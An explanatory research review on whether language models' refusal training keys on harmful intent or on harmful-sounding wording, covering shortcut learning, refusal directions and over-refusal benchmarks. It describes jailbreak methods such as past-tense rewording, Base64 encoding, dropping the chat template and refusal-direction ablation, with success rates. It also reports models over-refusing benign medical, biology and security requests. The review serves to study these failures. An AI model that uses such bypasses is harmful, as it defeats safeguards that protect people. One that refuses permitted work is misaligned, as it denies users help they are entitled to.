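# Do Language Models Refuse Harmful Intent or Harmful-Sounding Wording?

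## What does it mean to say that refusal responds to surface cues?

Companies that release chat assistants train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or harassment. This refusal training aims to produce a model that turns away people who want to do harm and helps everyone else. In practice, refusals have never matched that aim exactly. Models have declined harmless questions that happen to contain a violent verb. They have also answered harmful questions that they decline when the wording is different. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) reports that putting harmful requests into the past tense raised the share that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered from 1% to 88%, with up to 20 attempts per request.

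Both kinds of error may occur because refusal training teaches models to respond mainly to surface cues and only weakly to harmful intent. This is the surface-cue account. A surface cue is a feature of a request's wording, topic or format that is correlated with harmful requests in training data but does not make a request harmful.

### How refusal training works

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text by training on a very large and varied collection of it. Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. These examples pair instructions with good answers to make the model helpful, and harmful requests with refusals to make it refuse.

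Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective as a weighted sum:

L = α · Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(harmless request, answer)

In supervised training, ℓ is large when the model assigns low probability to the desired response, and training adjusts the model to make the total small. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much refusing counts relative to answering. The second sum matters because, with the first alone, a model could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

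A second stage usually follows, in which the model writes its own responses and a scoring rule or a second model rates them. In one common form of this reinforcement training, the model produces a group of responses to the same prompt, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. For a harmful prompt, the high-scoring responses are refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that the supervised examples for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 also included written reasoning about a content policy, so those models were trained on the reasons for a refusal as well as the refusal itself. The decision was still binary, with the model meant to comply if the prompt was safe and decline if it was unsafe.

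The safety examples are few compared with the requests they have to cover. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, took 2,000 hostile questions from a collection published by Anthropic, had GPT-3.5 write safe responses, and mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these pairs into 20,000 ordinary instructions. Adding a few hundred pairs, about 3% of the mix, made the models substantially safer. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, used 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones. Commercial developers presumably use more, but no data set can hold every phrasing of every harmful request. As Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out, refusal therefore depends on generalising from a few examples per harmful behaviour. Which new requests a model refuses then depends on which features of those examples it carries over.

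### Wording, intent and harm

A refusal could depend on at least three things: the wording of the request, the intent of the person asking, and the harm an answer would do. These are easy to confuse because harmful-sounding wording, harmful intent and actual harm often occur together, but they don't always.

Kim and Kim give the example of asking how to blow up a balloon, where the verb is alarming but the aim and the answer are harmless. A curious student who asks for working instructions for something dangerous has an innocent aim, but the answer could do damage if someone else used it. A person may also announce a plan to hurt somebody and then ask only for general background. Under the OpenAI policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, the model should decline this request because of the stated intent, even though the information alone is permissible.

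Yuan and colleagues also give a pair of prompts that shows how hard the three are to tell apart in practice. In both, the user asks for the same technical figures about setting off pyrotechnics from a distance. The model o3 fully answered the prompt that reads like an engineering exercise and declined the other, which is blunter. The information requested is the same, so the harm of the answer cannot explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to training that centres on the intent a prompt implies. They may be right, but the user states no harmful purpose in the blunter prompt either, and a model that responded only to blunt phrasing would have behaved the same way.

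A model receives only text, so it can infer intent only from wording. If its refusals depend on intent, it still refuses when someone rewords a request but keeps the same aim, and it stops refusing when the same words serve an innocent aim. Someone still has to judge what the aim is. Yuan and colleagues sorted prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious from the text of the prompt alone, and they acknowledge that the sorting is partly subjective.

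### Shortcuts, and two versions of the account

The sort of failure that the surface-cue account describes is known in machine learning as shortcut learning, which means learning an easy feature that predicts the right answer in training but fails when the data change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans. It did well on scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. It could then use the hospital's pneumonia rate to make a decent guess at the diagnosis with hardly any information about the patient's lungs.

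Ordinary testing could not have exposed this, because test scans from the same hospitals show the same tokens. By Geirhos and colleagues' definition, a shortcut passes tests on data like the training data and fails on data that differ systematically. They add that larger data sets do not eliminate shortcuts, because many reflect real regularities. Refusal involves such a regularity, since people who want to do harm tend to use harmful words. A model that declines 99% of a benchmark whose requests resemble its training examples may therefore have learned to respond to harm or to vocabulary. To tell which, testers need harmless requests that contain harmful-sounding words or harmful requests that avoid them.

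Surface cues can be lexical, topical or related to format. Lexical cues are words such as "vulnerability" and "exploit", which Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) mention in *DeShortcut-Align* and which are as frequent in legitimate security work as in safety data. Topical cues are subjects and activities. Xue and colleagues observe that a harmful request usually contains harmless parts, such as making a video, and that these can also become tied to refusal. Format cues concern the form of a request. Liu and colleagues mean the markers that a chat program puts around the user's text, but the term can also cover the request's language or encoding. Questions about explosives are harmful more often than questions about gardening, so a sensible person would take the topic into account. Topic still counts as a surface cue because it does not settle whether a given request is harmful.

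The account has a strong version and a weak one, and it is worth stating them precisely. Liu and colleagues divide a prompt into its semantic intent C and its shortcut features S. In that notation the strong version is

P(refuse | C, S) = P(refuse | S)

On the strong version of the claim that refusal responds to surface cues, only cues matter, so changing the intent while holding every cue fixed doesn't change the refusal rate. On the weak version, both intent and cues matter, but cues have a large effect, so changing them while holding the intent fixed changes the refusal rate a lot. Kim and Kim use a similar division into a semantic and a surface signal. They present it as a way of reasoning about influences on the model and don't imply that the network stores the two separately.

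The strong version is hard to believe. Kim and Kim trained a Llama model on refusals that began with a stock apology. The model refused too readily, but it still answered 39% of the harmless but alarmingly worded requests in one test set, compared with 2% of the plainly harmful requests in another. A model that only spotted a few forbidden words would be unlikely to show that gap. Wording might still explain it, since the harmless requests also differ from the harmful ones in their other words, and only closely matched pairs could rule this out. Neither Kim and Kim nor Liu and colleagues defend more than the weak version.

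In the weak version, by contrast, "much of the weight" is so vague that nearly any pattern of refusals fits it. It becomes a substantive claim only if it specifies how much the refusal rate changes when the cues change, compared with how much it changes when the intent changes.

### Mismatched generalization

Much of this thinking goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which examined why GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of that year, still gave harmful answers to suitably altered prompts after extensive safety training. The paper proposed two causes. The first was competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and some prompts make these goals conflict. The second was mismatched generalization.

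The argument for the second cause is that pretraining uses a larger and more diverse body of data than safety training, so a model acquires abilities that safety training doesn't cover. When a request draws on one of those abilities, the model can follow it but hasn't been trained to refuse requests of that kind, so it answers. The clearest example in Wei and colleagues is Base64, a standard scheme for writing data as letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4, the more capable model, could follow requests in Base64 that GPT-3.5 Turbo generally could not, and it complied with some harmful ones that it refused in plain English. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called safety-capability parity. They acknowledge that their evidence for the underlying cause was indirect,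 because the models were proprietary and outsiders could not study how safety training had worked on them.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates mismatched generalization as the claim that safety training on limited data tends to overfit to the patterns seen in training. This goes further than the original idea, which only predicts that refusals will be missing where safety training had no coverage. The original idea leaves open what the model learned from the inputs that training did cover. A model that recognizes harm very well in plain English could still fail to refuse a harmful request written in Base64.

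Mismatched generalization does not explain why a model would decline to discuss killing weeds, but "lexical overfitting" could. Bianchi and colleagues warned in 2023 that models trained mainly on unsafe instructions and refusals may overfit in this way and decline safe prompts that use similar language or touch on sensitive topics. The surface-cue account combines the two ideas by proposing that a model learns one response to cues, so it refuses harmless prompts that contain them and fails to refuse harmful prompts that lack them.

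### Four predictions

If the account is right, four things should follow.

1. Models refuse harmless requests that contain the cues. The comparison has to be with equally harmless requests that lack the cues, since a model that declined everything would satisfy the prediction trivially.

2. Models answer harmful requests that lack the cues. Rival explanations are harder to exclude here. Rewording can change what a request asks for, so that the new version really is less harmful. A reworded prompt can also exploit competing objectives. And if the model misunderstands the new version, its answer may be no evidence about refusal at all.

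3. Internal signals follow the cues. Whatever quantity inside the network drives refusal should be high for alarming wording, even in a harmless request, and low for harm in neutral wording. The strong version requires something further: if the network also contains a signal for harm itself, that signal has no influence on refusal.

4. A change that leaves requests untouched leaves refusals untouched. Suppose a developer takes a safety-trained model and trains it further on data with no harmful content, which is called benign fine-tuning. Harmful requests contain the same words after this as before, so a response to those words should survive. The inference assumes that further training does not wear away the learned response itself. If the prediction fails, then, the account could still be correct about what sets off a refusal while leaving out what keeps the response in place.

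### How researchers measure refusal

The first two predictions concern behaviour, and researchers test them with rates. The refusal rate is the share of requests in a set that a model declines. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. The harmful-compliance rate, which most papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. For a set of harmful requests, the two rates need not add up to 100%, because a response can be garbled, off-topic or too vague to harm anyone. Wei and colleagues labelled responses by hand and put unclear cases in a separate category, but they did not check on-topic answers for accuracy.

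Hand labelling is slow, so most studies use an automatic judge. The simplest kind searches for stock phrases. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This method cannot show whether a response is coherent or harmful, so they added a guard model, a separate classifier that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Xue and colleagues derive both of their rates from refusal keywords, so nonsense counts as harmful compliance if it contains none of those keywords.

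Other studies prompt a large language model to do the grading. Kim and Kim compared such a model's verdicts with human ones and found high agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The measured rate of harmful compliance can depend heavily on the judge. In the past-tense test of GPT-4o, the rate was 88% with GPT-4 as judge, 73% with a keyword rule and 65% with Llama-3 70B. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also counted a request as answered if any of its 20 attempts succeeded, which gives a higher rate than a single attempt would. Comparisons within one study are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

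The third prediction calls for a look inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, the activations. One can treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and ask in which direction harmful requests lie from harmless ones. The usual method is difference of means:

r = (mean activation over harmful requests) − (mean activation over harmless requests)

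Arditi and colleagues computed r from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at a chosen layer and token position. Adding r to the activations of 13 open models made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga, and its output claimed that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the component along r reduced refusals of harmful requests. A direction with these two effects is called a refusal direction.

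Later work has identified more than one relevant direction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the refusal direction from a harmfulness direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat program's closing markers, clustered by whether the model went on to refuse. Refusal itself may also involve several directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports geometrically distinct directions for different categories of refusal, across 11 sets of examples.

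The difference-of-means vector r reflects every average difference between the two sets of requests. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful requests from safety benchmarks and their harmless ones from a general instruction set, and such sets differ in vocabulary and topic as well as in harm. A direction labelled "harmfulness" could therefore partly represent alarming words.

To measure how well a direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, researchers score each request by projecting its activations onto the direction, then compute the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If the two sets use different vocabularies, a high AUC may reflect that difference. The AUC also measures only whether the activations contain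 information that separates the sets. Testing whether refusals depend on that information requires adding or removing the direction and counting the refusals again.

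## How could safety training teach cues instead of intent?

Refusal training mostly shows a model which requests to decline, but not why. If a surface cue and harmful intent occur together in nearly all the examples, a model that relies on the cue responds almost the same way as one that judges intent. Training then does little to favour either, so which one the model learns depends largely on which is easier.

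### What the loss measures

For a single training example, the supervised loss is

ℓ(x, y) = − Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request, y is the response the developer wants, yₜ is the t-th token of that response, and π is the probability the model assigns to that token given everything before it. Training computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight whose gradient is close to zero hardly moves.

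Liu and colleagues write a request as X = (C, S), where C is the intent and S is the cues. The intent depends on how the parts of the request fit together. The cues are sensitive words and the chat template, which is the markers and standing instructions around the user's text. Xue and colleagues use "refusal triggers" to mean what remains of a harmful training prompt after the explicitly harmful words are deleted.

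The request affects the loss only through the probabilities the model assigns to the response, so two models that assign the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one uses C and the other uses S.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer has 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. A cue, such as the word "exploit", appears in 490 of the harmful prompts and 10 of the harmless ones. The developer later adds 250 harmless prompts that all contain the cue.

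| | Cue present | Cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 490 | 10 |
| Harmless prompts | 10 | 490 |
| Harmless prompts added later | 250 | 0 |

The rule "refuse if the cue is present" is correct on 980 of the original 1,000 prompts, so a model that judged intent perfectly would get only 20 more right.

The effect on the gradient is just as large. Suppose a very simple model computes the probability of refusal, p, from a weighted sum of intent and cue, each coded as +1 or −1. The label y is 1 for prompts the model should refuse and 0 for the others. Each prompt then pushes up the weight on intent by an amount equal to the model's error, |p − y|. Before training, p is 0.5 for every prompt, so the total push from 1,000 prompts is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500.

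Suppose the model learns the cue first. Using only the cue, its best predictions are p = 0.98 when the cue is present and p = 0.02 when it is absent. Its error is then 0.02 on 980 prompts and 0.98 on the 20 exceptions, for a total of 19.6 + 19.6 = 39.2. The push towards learning intent has fallen by 92%, although the model has learned nothing about intent. Half of the remaining push comes from the 20 exceptions, which a large network can memorise.

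With the 250 extra prompts, the cue rule is still right 980 times, but now out of 1,250, so its accuracy drops to 78.4% and using intent can add 21.6 points. The best cue-only model's average error per prompt rises from 0.04 to about 0.29, so each prompt pushes the model about seven times as hard towards using intent.

The toy model shows why a language model might learn intent late, but not why it would fail to learn intent at all. The push towards intent never quite reaches zero, and intent predicts the right answer perfectly, so a language model trained for long enough would learn it. The toy model also assumes, without argument, that a language model learns the cue first.

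### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Research on simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple solutions, is relevant to both points. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built artificial data sets in which some features were simpler than others. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed to form a boundary between the two classes. In one data set, a single cut along one coordinate classified 95% of examples correctly. A network could classify every example correctly using any one of the other coordinates, but only if it learned a pattern of seven alternating bands.

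The networks scored about 95% on new data. When Shah and colleagues scrambled the simple coordinate, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, so the networks were not using the perfect features. Networks of the same size reached 100% when the simple coordinate was removed from the training data, so they had enough capacity to learn those features. The original networks scored between 98% and 99.9% on their own training data. The simple coordinate alone could not produce scores that high, so the networks must have fitted most of the exceptions in some way that did not carry over to new data. Memorising the 20 exceptions in the invented example would produce the same pattern.

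Gradient starvation is an explanation of how this happens. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general definition. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the training data and zⱼ* the network's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

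dzⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0

Strengthening one feature in the data leaves the trained network less responsive to the other. As in the invented example, this happens because once the network classifies an example correctly using the first feature it learned, that example contributes little to the gradient for anything else. The paper proves that starvation occurs for two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled. The proof assumes two classes, a loss that penalizes large weights, and a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its weights.

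*Gradient Starvation* points out that starvation can help by stopping a network from fitting noise, provided that the dominant feature stays reliable after training.

### Is intent still hard to learn after pretraining?

Shah and colleagues trained most of their networks on artificial data, and none of them was a pretrained language model. A language model has already learned a great deal before safety training, and it may represent intent in a form that is easy to use. If so, the cue would have less of an advantage over intent.

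Some older evidence suggests that pretraining helps. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) conjectures that pretraining protects models from the simplicity bias found in models trained from scratch. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tested the language model RoBERTa on tasks where a linguistic rule and a surface rule fit equally well. With enough pretraining, RoBERTa relied more on the linguistic rule.

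In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small model, to write positive text when a target feature was present in the prompt and negative text when it was absent. During training, a second, irrelevant feature usually accompanied the target. They varied how easily the pretrained model could detect each feature, which they called its extractability, and how often the irrelevant feature appeared without the target.

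Both the target's extractability and the share of training prompts containing only the irrelevant feature mattered. With the most extractable target, the model earned high reward on such prompts even when training included none of them. With three harder targets, they had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data. In the invented example, harmless prompts with the cue make up 1% of the data before the addition and 20.8% after it. Judging by Cruz and colleagues' results, either share could be enough or too little, depending on how extractable harmful intent is compared with alarming words. They did not test harmful intent, and they studied one irrelevant feature at a time, whereas real prompts contain many.

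So the premise that cues are easier than intent is plausible for a language model but needs evidence from safety training itself.

### Watching a safety-training run

In DeShortcut-Align, Liu and colleagues tracked four quantities while training a reasoning model for safety with reinforcement learning: the reward, the over-refusal rate, the safety lost when the chat template was removed (the template gap), and the size of the policy-gradient loss, a rough gauge of how much learning signal remains.

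From step 0 to 40, the reward rose quickly, over-refusal rose, and the template gap widened. From step 40 to 100, the reward stayed near its maximum and the gap narrowed, but over-refusal kept rising. After about step 100, the reward levelled off near 1.0 and the policy-gradient loss fell sharply.

Liu and colleagues interpret these measurements as showing a format phase, then a lexical phase, then gradient starvation. This interpretation is reasonable, but the curves don't establish it. For instance, over-refusal could rise because the model responds more to sensitive words, responds more to sensitive topics, or becomes more cautious in general.

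A separate test supports the lexical part. Liu and colleagues took 150 harmful prompts and had GPT-4o write 150 harmless counterparts that kept the sensitive words. A model with 7 billion parameters that had gone through ordinary reinforcement training withheld harmful help on 98.7% of the harmful prompts, but also failed to fully answer 94.7% of the harmless ones. This is close to what the strong version of the surface-cue account predicts.

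This result is less decisive than it looks, however. An answer with an unnecessary safety warning counted as a refusal, which inflates the second figure. Liu and colleagues also describe using harmless prompts in safety training only as part of their remedy. If training without the remedy included none, the model could earn full reward by refusing everything, without relying on cues. The trained model did not refuse everything, since it still solved 91.8% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark. But maths problems differ from harmful requests in nearly every respect, so the model may have learned only a very coarse distinction.

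The fall in learning signal needs care too. This form of training compares each response with the others in its group, and response i counts for or against a change in the weights according to its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the reward of the response, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every response in the group gets the same reward, then rᵢ = μ, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the policy gradient. Liu and colleagues give a sound proof of this. The learning signal therefore disappears whenever the reward reaches its ceiling, whatever the model has learned, so a model that judged intent perfectly would produce the same flat curve. The over-refusal is the evidence that something remained unlearned. The vanishing signal explains only why further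 training on the same prompts would not fix the over-refusal.

Liu and colleagues also offer a mathematical sketch, which they call heuristic. It predicts the response from a weighted sum of C and S, and it assumes that C varies widely between prompts while S hardly varies at all. The gradient for S is then less noisy, so training adjusts the weight on S first. Because refusals are nearly all alike, a constant prediction fits them well, and the error disappears before the weight on C has moved far. In mathematics the right answers differ from problem to problem, so a constant prediction fails and the error persists. (The effect of stock refusal sentences belongs here too, since they make the target even more uniform.)

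But a cue that hardly varies can't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the sketch describes a model learning to always refuse. That may fit the chat template, which surrounds every prompt, but it fits poorly for a word like "exploit", which is useful as a cue only because some prompts contain it and others don't.

### Removing the chat template

The template findings are easier to assess because Liu and colleagues varied only the template, giving models the same harmful prompts with and without it. The guard model Llama Guard judged the responses. The table shows harmful-compliance rates averaged over three benchmarks, calculated from their figures. Each cell lists the rate with the template, then the rate without it.

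| Model | Before this training | After supervised training | After reinforcement training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 53.6% / 54.8% | 9.8% / 22.6% | 0.1% / 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 39.1% / 37.8% | 4.6% / 12.2% | 0.5% / 12.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.2% / 43.0% | 5.2% / 21.0% | 0.5% / 13.9% |

Every trained model complied more often without the template. On one benchmark the 7B model's compliance rate rose from 1% to 22% after supervised training. When Liu and colleagues repeated supervised training three times on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the gap grew each time, from 6 points to between 21 and 25.

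But most of what these models learned did not depend on the template. Supervised training cut the 7B model's harmful compliance by 44 points with the template and by 32 points without it, so about three quarters of the improvement remained without the template. For reinforcement training, the share was about 90%. Qwen3-4B already had a gap of nearly 14 points before this training, and the gap stayed about the same size afterward. That gap must have come from something earlier, perhaps the developer's own safety training.

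A gap can also appear without the template acting as a cue for harm. Without the markers that separate the user's text from the reply, a chat model may continue the text instead of responding to it as an assistant, and its refusal training covered only the assistant's role. This would still be a weakness, but it is closer to mismatched generalization than to a false association between the template and harm.

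Using Llama Guard as the judge also adds some uncertainty. On 150 sampled cases, it agreed with human experts about 98.7% of the responses from Liu and colleagues' improved model but only 77.3% of those from the untrained model, where it overstated harmful compliance. Liu and colleagues don't report a similar check for the ordinary safety-trained models that show the largest gaps.

### When sentence structure becomes a cue

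Cues can be much less obvious than a template or an alarming word. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) examines the order of parts of speech in a sentence. If a pattern such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb is common in one subject domain and rare elsewhere, a model may learn to associate the pattern with that domain. It should not use the pattern to tell what a sentence is about, because the same pattern can fit many meanings.

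To test this, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 statements linking pairs of names, such as Paris and France. Each domain, such as countries or genres, had its own grammatical pattern. The models then had to complete the pairs in sentences that used either the pattern from the pair's own domain or a pattern from another domain.

The 13B instruction-tuned model completed 94% of the pairs correctly with the familiar pattern and 40% with a borrowed one. The 7B model scored 92% and 51%, and the 1B model scored 93% and 42%. Changing the meaning had little effect. When Shaib and colleagues replaced key words with their antonyms but kept the familiar grammar, the 13B model still gave the expected answer 93% of the time. But grammar alone was not enough, since the figure fell to 13% with random words of the right parts of speech.

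This is good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a language model an unintended association. However, the association in the training data was as strong as possible because every domain had exactly one pattern, which would rarely be true of real data.

Shaib and colleagues also found that OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when they began each request with a phrase typical of a harmless part of its fine-tuning data. They attribute the drop to learned sentence structure, but their other results fit that explanation badly. A version of the phrase with synonyms and the same grammatical pattern lowered the refusal rate only to 35.7%. If grammar were the cue, the two versions should have had similar effects, so the exact wording seems to have mattered more. Phrases from mathematics data sometimes lowered the refusal rate and sometimes raised it, in one case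 to 78.5%. An added phrase can also give the model a different task, creating competing objectives, and a lower refusal rate does not by itself show that the answers were harmful.

Shaib and colleagues also ran a version of the domain test on finished models. On a task about the sentiment of short messages, GPT-4o's accuracy was 69% with instruction patterns that suited it and 36% with others that had the same meaning. They call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model had been trained on the data in question. They tested no reasoning models.

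### Does this carry over to frontier training?

The models in DeShortcut-Align have at most 14 billion parameters, and their safety training used about 1,000 harmful prompts in the supervised stage and 400 or fewer in the reinforcement stage. Frontier developers train much larger models on much more data. Whether the same dynamics appear at that scale is an open question, according to Liu and colleagues.

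Size alone probably doesn't remove the problem. Their own results are mixed. After reinforcement training, the 14B model refused fewer harmless prompts than the 7B model (42% against 74%, averaged over three test sets) but had a larger template gap. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) provides better evidence from the Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All three went through supervised training on the same data, with the same accidental correlations, such as one between prompts written in Malay or Indonesian and short replies. The smallest model followed the correlations most consistently, but all three had clearly learned them. The paper also reports many similar failures in frontier models. However, none of the three correlations it compares across sizes concerns refusal.

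A model doesn't always learn a shortcut from a correlation in its training data, though. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted misleading patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training data for Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Across 162 trained models, the higher level sometimes hurt accuracy badly, sometimes made little difference and occasionally came with a small improvement. The result also depended on the task and the training method. Larger models may have been more robust, but Shuieh and colleagues call that finding inconclusive. Most of their patterns were in the answers, whereas a refusal cue is in the request, so their experiments are only loosely comparable to safety training.

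The composition of the data probably matters more than the number of parameters. The 98% in the invented example comes entirely from how rarely the cue appears in harmless prompts, so the cue rule would be far less accurate if the data included many harmless security questions and violent idioms. Training on written reasoning about a policy, as OpenAI did for o1 and o3, might also help, because the desired response then varies with the details of the request and a cue alone can't predict it. But this doesn't guarantee success, since the supervised examples in DeShortcut-Align apparently contained written reasoning too, and the resulting 7B model still refused 49% of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts. Without access to a frontier developer's data, outsiders can't calculate how well a cue rule would do on it.

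## Do models refuse harmless requests that sound harmful?

Models have often refused harmless requests that sound harmful, although the rate varies widely with the model and the test. Researchers can measure this without seeing any developer's training data by writing harmless requests that contain the suspected cues and counting how many a model declines.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten harmless questions, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a figure of speech, such as killing time at an airport. Others put a violent verb in a harmless setting such as a video game, ask what a particular crime is, or ask for private details about a fictional character. Another 200 questions are unsafe counterparts that differ from the harmless ones by as few words as possible. These are included because a model that answered everything would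 get a perfect score on the harmless questions.

Annotators classified each response as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. A partial refusal might object to a question and then answer it. With its original system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. An early Mistral model refused almost none, but it also fully answered 64% of the unsafe questions.

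Röttger and colleagues conclude that lexical overfitting is the likely cause, but two of their results suggest that it isn't the only one. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions with a safe setting, even though its replies mostly acknowledged the setting, so it had not simply missed what the questions meant. Removing the system prompt cut full refusals from 38% to 14% on the same questions, so a general level of caution matters as well as vocabulary. XSTest also has no set of equally harmless questions in neutral words, which is needed to test whether surface cues cause the refusals.

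*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Mixtral, an open model, produced harmful requests in ten categories and rewrote each one as five requests that were meant to be harmless but likely to draw a refusal. Three other models then voted on which rewrites were harmless. The benchmark has 80,000 of these prompts, plus 600 harmful ones for comparison. A hard subset contains about 1,300 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused.

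Cui and colleagues count a response as over-refusal if the model gives no helpful answer even though a safe and plausible one exists. Their definition covers less obvious cases than XSTest does, such as a shopkeeper who asks how people usually shoplift. On the hard subset of their prompts, Claude 3 Opus refused 91%, Llama 3 70B refused 38% and GPT-4o refused 7%. Across 32 models, those that refused a larger share of harmful prompts also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

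The hard subset exaggerates how often models over-refuse in ordinary use, because it consists of prompts that models had already refused. Some of its prompts may also deserve refusal. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the rewrites were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be harmful. They say the true figure is lower, but 1.8% of the 80,000 accepted prompts is about 1,400, more than the whole hard subset. Harmful prompts that passed the vote would be more concentrated in the hard subset, because models refuse harmful prompts more often.

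### How often do current models over-refuse?

XSTest is now too easy to distinguish between leading models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that they wrote refusals to between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's harmless questions. The same models refused more often on newer tests, rejecting 15% to 45% of the harmless prompts in FalseReject and 6% to 33% of OR-Bench's hard subset.

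These figures exclude requests that a separate classifier blocked. On the hard subset, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model itself declined another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal therefore came from the classifier. A classifier may also rely on surface cues, but its mistakes are not evidence of what the model learned from refusal training.

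The distinction matters because some of the highest recent refusal rates come from Anthropic's models, which run behind such classifiers. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well language models simulate environments, Anthropic's filters stopped 41% of Claude Opus 5.5's items and 80% of Claude Fable 5's. Four Claude releases were affected, and the 16 models from outside those releases had no refusals of this kind. Some of the items may have been risky, so some of these refusals may have been correct.

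Medical exam questions are a clearer case. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused so many questions that it came last in raw accuracy on several benchmarks, even though it was the most accurate model on the questions it answered. Three other models refused at most 0.4% of questions on text benchmarks. On biology research prompts, *RefusalBench* (2026) found that 92% of Claude Opus 4.7's responses in the benign tier were refusals, though that tier had only 12 prompts.

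Anthropic deliberately accepts some over-refusal, saying that Fable 5.1's classifiers will continue to block some benign or borderline uses while it works on their accuracy. By contrast, Anthropic reports very low over-refusal for Fable 5 on requests about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. A single over-refusal rate for a model therefore doesn't show the large differences between subjects.

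### Refusal triggers

A benchmark can show that a model over-refuses, but not which part of its training is responsible. Xue and colleagues looked for the source in refusal triggers, which are whole requests, rather than single words, built from the harmless parts of harmful training requests. To extract them, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each training request and rewrite the request around those events. If GPT-4o declined to answer the rewritten request, they repeated the extraction. One trigger is a request for legal and secure ways to retrieve documents from an office filing cabinet.

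They then safety-trained a Llama 3 model that had refused only 4% of these triggers. With the weight α on harmful examples set to 0.2, the trained model refused 71%. Paraphrasing the triggers while keeping every person, object and action left the rate at about 71%. Dropping one element lowered it to 64%, and dropping elements freely lowered it to 45%. Since paraphrasing made so little difference, the surface cues that the model associated with refusal seem to be the topics of the training requests more than their exact words.

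Xue and colleagues also examined the activations of a Llama 2 model after safety training. For each harmless request in a set of ordinary chat prompts, they found the most similar triggers by comparing activations at the final token, averaged from layer 15 onward. Requests that the model refused were closer to the triggers than requests it answered.

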